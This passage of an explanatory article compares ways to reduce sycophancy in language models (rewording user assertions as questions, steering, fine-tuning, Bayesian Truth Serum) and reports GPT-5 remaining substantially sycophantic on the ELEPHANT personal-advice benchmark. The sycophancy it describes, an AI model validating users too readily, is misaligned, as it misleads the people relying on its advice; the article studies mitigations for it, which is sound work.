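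A rollback is fast and doesn't require understanding the cause, but it removes any improvements in the update. It helps only if the previous version behaved better.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported further changes to reduce sycophancy. Ye and colleagues point out that GPT-5 was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, the benchmark for personal advice. Both findings can be true, because a model can improve on the behaviours its developer measures and still validate users too readily elsewhere.

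### Which method suits which situation?

Users of a commercial chatbot usually can't change its weights or activations, so prompting is their only option. Mytsyk and colleagues report that *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois et al., UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that turning a user's assertion into a neutral question worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. For example, "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney" would become "What is the capital of Australia?" This removes the opinion before the model can defer to it, but it also removes any useful information the opinion contained.

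Developers with access to the weights have more choices:

| Method | What it needs | Cost | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A suitable instruction or rewording | A few extra tokens per request | Delete the instruction |
| Steering | Contrasting examples and access to activations | Little computation, but many settings to test | Stop adding the vector |
| Supervised fine-tuning or DPO | Correct answers or pairs of replies | Under an hour per run for small models | Remove the added weights or restore the old model |
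| Bayesian Truth Serum | Questions, but no correct answers | About 80 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning | Remove the added weights or restore the old model |

If a developer has reliable answers and expects to use the model for a long time, training is the best place to start. The examples should include users who are right and users who bring evidence, not just users who are wrong. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that this mix reduces the damage to useful updating but doesn't always prevent it.

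Steering makes more sense when a developer wants to vary its strength between requests or try a change before paying for training. Reversibility is a weaker reason to choose it, because developers can also switch off LoRA's added weights unless they have merged them into the model.

Developers can also combine methods. On tests of following formatting instructions, adding Heyman and Vandeputte's single-layer edit to a prompt raised Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 72.5% to 89.8%, while coherence fell from 84.6 to 82.2 out of 100. A similar combination might reduce deference with weaker steering, but if the prompt and the edit each make a model slightly too stubborn, using both could do more harm than either alone.
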